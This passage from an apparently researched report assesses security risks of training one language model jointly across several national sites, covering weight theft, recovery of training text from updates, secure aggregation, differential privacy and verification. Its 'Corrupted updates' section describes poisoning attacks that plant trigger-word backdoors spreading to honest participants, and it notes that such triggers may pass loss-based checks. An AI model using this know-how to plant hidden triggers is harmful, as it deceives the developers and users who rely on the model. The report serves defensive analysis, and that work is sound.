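| One model split between sites | the site's own layers | activations and their gradients | the sites with the first and last layers need it |

### Weights at several sites

With DiLoCo, a thief who breaks into any one site gets the whole model. If each of four sites independently has a 2% chance of having its weights stolen during a run, the chance of at least one theft is 7.8%. The synchroniser and any relay servers or saved copies need protection too.

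How much a theft matters depends on the model. Lidin and colleagues let anyone with enough GPUs hold all the weights of Covenant-72B and then published them, so a thief would have gained little. A safety project may have more to lose. For example, it might not want to publish the unfiltered model from a study of dangerous knowledge.

If the sites split one model between them, a break-in at one site exposes only some of the layers. However, a participant could leave, rejoin under another name and collect the remaining layers over time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by regularly multiplying one layer's weight matrix by a random matrix and the next layer's by its inverse. The changes cancel out within the current model, but not between layers collected at different times. For example, weights of 2 and 3 multiply to 6. If the first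 is multiplied by 5 and the second divided by 5, they become 10 and 0.6, which still multiply to 6, but the old 2 and the new 0.6 multiply to 1.2.

These changes made training 1.6% slower, and applying 10,000 of them to models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters left perplexity almost unchanged. An attacker who tried to repair mismatched layers by further training needed at least 60% of the tokens required to train from scratch.

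The method assumes many participants, each with a tiny share of the machines. With two national sites, however, each would permanently hold half the model, so a thief could steal all of it by breaking into both. Researchers who want to study the model's internals would also have to bring the weights together in one place.

### What updates reveal about the training text

*The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for joint pre-training, arguing that organisations could combine private data without disclosing it. Later attacks show that keeping the text on each organisation's own machines is not enough to keep it private.

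The risk is greatest when someone sees a single site's update from a small batch. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) reconstructed text from such updates of a 4-billion-parameter model. Their attack still scored over 70% on a measure of word overlap with the original text after they added weak random noise to the updates.

A participant who sees only the average can also recover other participants' training text. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar et al., 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker subtracts its own contribution, leaving the average of the others. Each time the attacker identifies a sentence, it subtracts that sentence's gradient too, which exposes fainter ones. On models with 160 million to 6 billion parameters, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences verbatim when the number of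 tokens in the average was at most four times the model's width. With much more text, recovery fell towards zero.

Pre-training is far beyond that limit. In the two-site example, each outer gradient reflects 1.3 billion tokens, about 250,000 times the width of a model of that size. Recovering whole sentences from such a gradient looks very unlikely, although these experiments did not test DiLoCo at that scale. Fine-tuning on a small set of sensitive documents carries much more risk. If all the text is public, the countries can ignore this risk.

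#### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the sites compute their average without showing anyone the individual updates. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes the usual method, in which each pair of sites agrees on a random mask that one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose three sites have updates of 3, 5 and 4, and the masks are 7 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 4 for B and C:

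| | Update | Masks | What the site sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 3 | +7 +2 | 12 |
| Site B | 5 | −7 +4 | 2 |
| Site C | 4 | −2 −4 | −2 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Masks take little computing. In *SecFD-FL* (2026), they took less than 0.1% of the training time for a model with only 46,860 weights. At the same rate, masks for 14 billion weights would occupy one ordinary processor for about 50 minutes per round, but a supercomputer could divide this work among thousands of processors. The practical problems are bigger. Masked numbers all look random, so a site can't leave out the small ones the way SparseLoCo does. If a site fails halfway through an exchange, the others also have to remove its masks before they can use the sum.

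Some systems compute on encrypted numbers instead, and their reported overhead varies widely. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports little extra time and no loss of accuracy for language-model adapters. In *SHE-LoRA* (2025), fully encrypting the adapters of a 3-billion-parameter model took each participant 311 to 653 seconds per round.

Secure aggregation is useless with only two sites, since each can subtract its own update from the sum to recover the other's. With more sites, it prevents attacks on individual updates, but the average is still open to attacks like that of Shrikanth and colleagues.

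#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects the average and the finished model as well. The training program limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise, so that the result would be nearly as likely without that example. The parameter ε sets the strength of the protection. Roughly, one example can make any outcome at most *e*^ε times as likely, which is about 20 times for ε = 3 and 3,000 times for ε = 8.

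The noise makes the model worse. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives these accuracies for two models with 1 billion parameters:

| Model and task | Without differential privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, sorting news by topic | 90.1% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 79.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% |
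| VaultGemma, sorting news by topic | 90.7% | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| VaultGemma, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 59.9% | 37.7% | 36.3% |

Guessing would score about 33% on the sentence task, so the noise destroyed most of what the models had learned about it. Google used differential privacy to pre-train VaultGemma. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that tests detected no memorised training text, but that the model is less capable than those trained without differential privacy.

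Adding less noise would preserve more accuracy, but it is hard to know how little is safe. Every noise level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried prevented exact recovery from a 160-million-parameter model, but the attack by Kalikman and colleagues still recovered much of the text when the noise was weak. A project with sensitive data should therefore rely on the mathematical guarantee rather than on the failure of one known attack.

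### Corrupted updates

A site can spoil the shared model through a software fault or on purpose. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) tested a deliberate attack on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Sixteen participants trained adapters and averaged them with those of their neighbours. One participant had trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word, and the behaviour spread to participants who had never seen such an example. The worst-affected honest model refused up to 78% of requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without an attacker. The models showed hardly any sign of the attack for the first twelve rounds.

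As a defence, the recipients of each adapter tested its behaviour and voted on whether to accept it. This reduced the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, while rejecting at most 4.7% of honest adapters. The tests check only for planted refusals, and the vote works only if most recipients are honest. It doesn't work with only two sites, because neither can outvote the other.

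Splitting the model doesn't remove this danger. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack by someone who controls only one middle stage of the model.

Robust averaging is a defence that takes less computation and needs no knowledge of the attack. If three sites propose changes of 1.0, 1.2 and 100 for a weight, the mean is about 34, but the median is 1.2. But an honest site can also be an outlier. If only one country trains on Czech text, the median may discard much of what its replica learned.

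There is little direct evidence on language models. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) reports successful training with three faulty workers out of 20, but the model had only 0.4 million parameters and was trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time.

The Covenant-72B run used checks at a much larger scale. Its scoring program measured the loss on a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's update. To catch participants who copied others' work, it compared the improvement on their assigned text with that on other text. It also scaled the updates relative to their median size so that no single one could dominate. However, Lidin and colleagues did not stage an attack to test these checks. An update that plants a hidden trigger might pass them, because the model would still behave normally on ordinary text.

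### Checking a site's work by recomputation

The most direct check is to repeat a site's computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) has two or more computers do the same job and compare short fingerprints of the results. If the fingerprints differ, a referee finds the first training step on which the computers disagree, and then the first such operation within it. The referee recomputes only that operation, so it can run on a small machine. The method identifies the wrong result as long as at least one of the computers is honest.

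Checking a site's training by repeating all of it at least doubles the computing. All computers must also round the same way, which made training a 1-billion-parameter model take about 60% longer. With this slowdown, two sites would together do the work of 1.25 ordinary sites, or 0.63 if they also repeated all of each other's work. Cryptographic proofs don't need a second computer, but they take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the training itself.

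Partners could instead recheck a random 5% of the rounds. They would have a 40% chance of catching a site that cheated in ten rounds, but only a 5% chance of catching one that cheated in a single round. Spot checks are therefore better at catching persistent faults than a single well-timed attack. Whoever repeats the work also needs the training text, so this check is impossible if the text is not allowed to leave its site.

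### Hiding updates makes them harder to inspect

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that a partner would need to inspect to find a bad one. *FedReason* (2026) notes that it can't be combined with screening methods that compare the sites' individual models. Differential privacy interferes less with detection, but its noise still makes corrupted updates harder to distinguish from honest ones (*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, 2026).

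Some newer systems let participants jointly compute a robust average without seeing each other's updates. *Giskard* (2026) describes one that divides this work among committees of participants. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) describes another that reveals only how far apart the updates are. The second system performed well in language-model fine-tuning, but its guarantee holds only if fewer than a third of the sites are faulty, so tolerating one faulty site takes at least four sites.

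A few national centres that train on public text should probably leave their updates visible to each other and inspect them, because they have little to hide and even an honest partner can have a broken node. If the text is confidential, they may have to accept weaker checks or train separate models.

### Who decides on release?

With DiLoCo, any site can publish the model without the others' consent. Only an agreement can prevent this, and nobody can take back the weights from a country that leaves partway through. Before the first round, the partners should therefore settle who may release the model, which safety tests must come first, what happens to intermediate copies, and who takes on the legal duties of the model's developer. If the model's layers are split between sites, a release needs every site's cooperation, so any one site can block it by withholding its layers.

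Export controls on chips affect which machines a country can buy, but a joint run sends weights across borders, not chips. Those weights may fall under national rules on exporting software or technical data, which are often less strict for published material. Each computing centre also has its own rules on who may log in and from where. A project needs legal advice on all these rules for every pair of countries, including how they apply to weights exchanged before publication.

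### Effects on international agreements

Many proposals for limiting or monitoring AI development assume that inspectors can find the large clusters where companies train their strongest models. Low-communication training weakens this assumption because many smaller sites can train a model together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption increasingly fragile. It also discusses a more radical objection from Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing that no government could realistically control as a whole.

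Epoch AI expects the effect to be limited for now. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks such networks are unlikely to gather enough chips to catch up this decade, although comparisons with Bitcoin and a large volunteer computing project suggest that they could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Even without catching up, the networks would put some models out of reach of rules that depend on finding large data centres.

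Other researchers want to change what governments monitor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* (2026) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because only a few companies can make chips and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. Rahman, also at MIRI, concludes that rules based on cluster size alone leave a gap, and recommends a chip registry, memory limits for unregistered hardware, whistleblower protection and inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns, however, that even small advances in distributed training might require very invasive monitoring.

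However, the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that large-scale AI still needs a lot of physical hardware, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says it is possible to verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years, given serious effort, but this would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* adds that low-communication methods don't reduce the computing a model needs, so export controls on chips remain relevant.

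The extra-compute factor supports this counter-view, since a run spread over many sites needs more chips or more time than one in a single cluster. A group of public supercomputers would be especially easy to monitor, because governments already know about the machines and approve the grants. The counter-view is most convincing for the largest runs. The lower an agreement sets its limit, the fewer chips a forbidden run needs, and the less it helps to be able to see the biggest sites.
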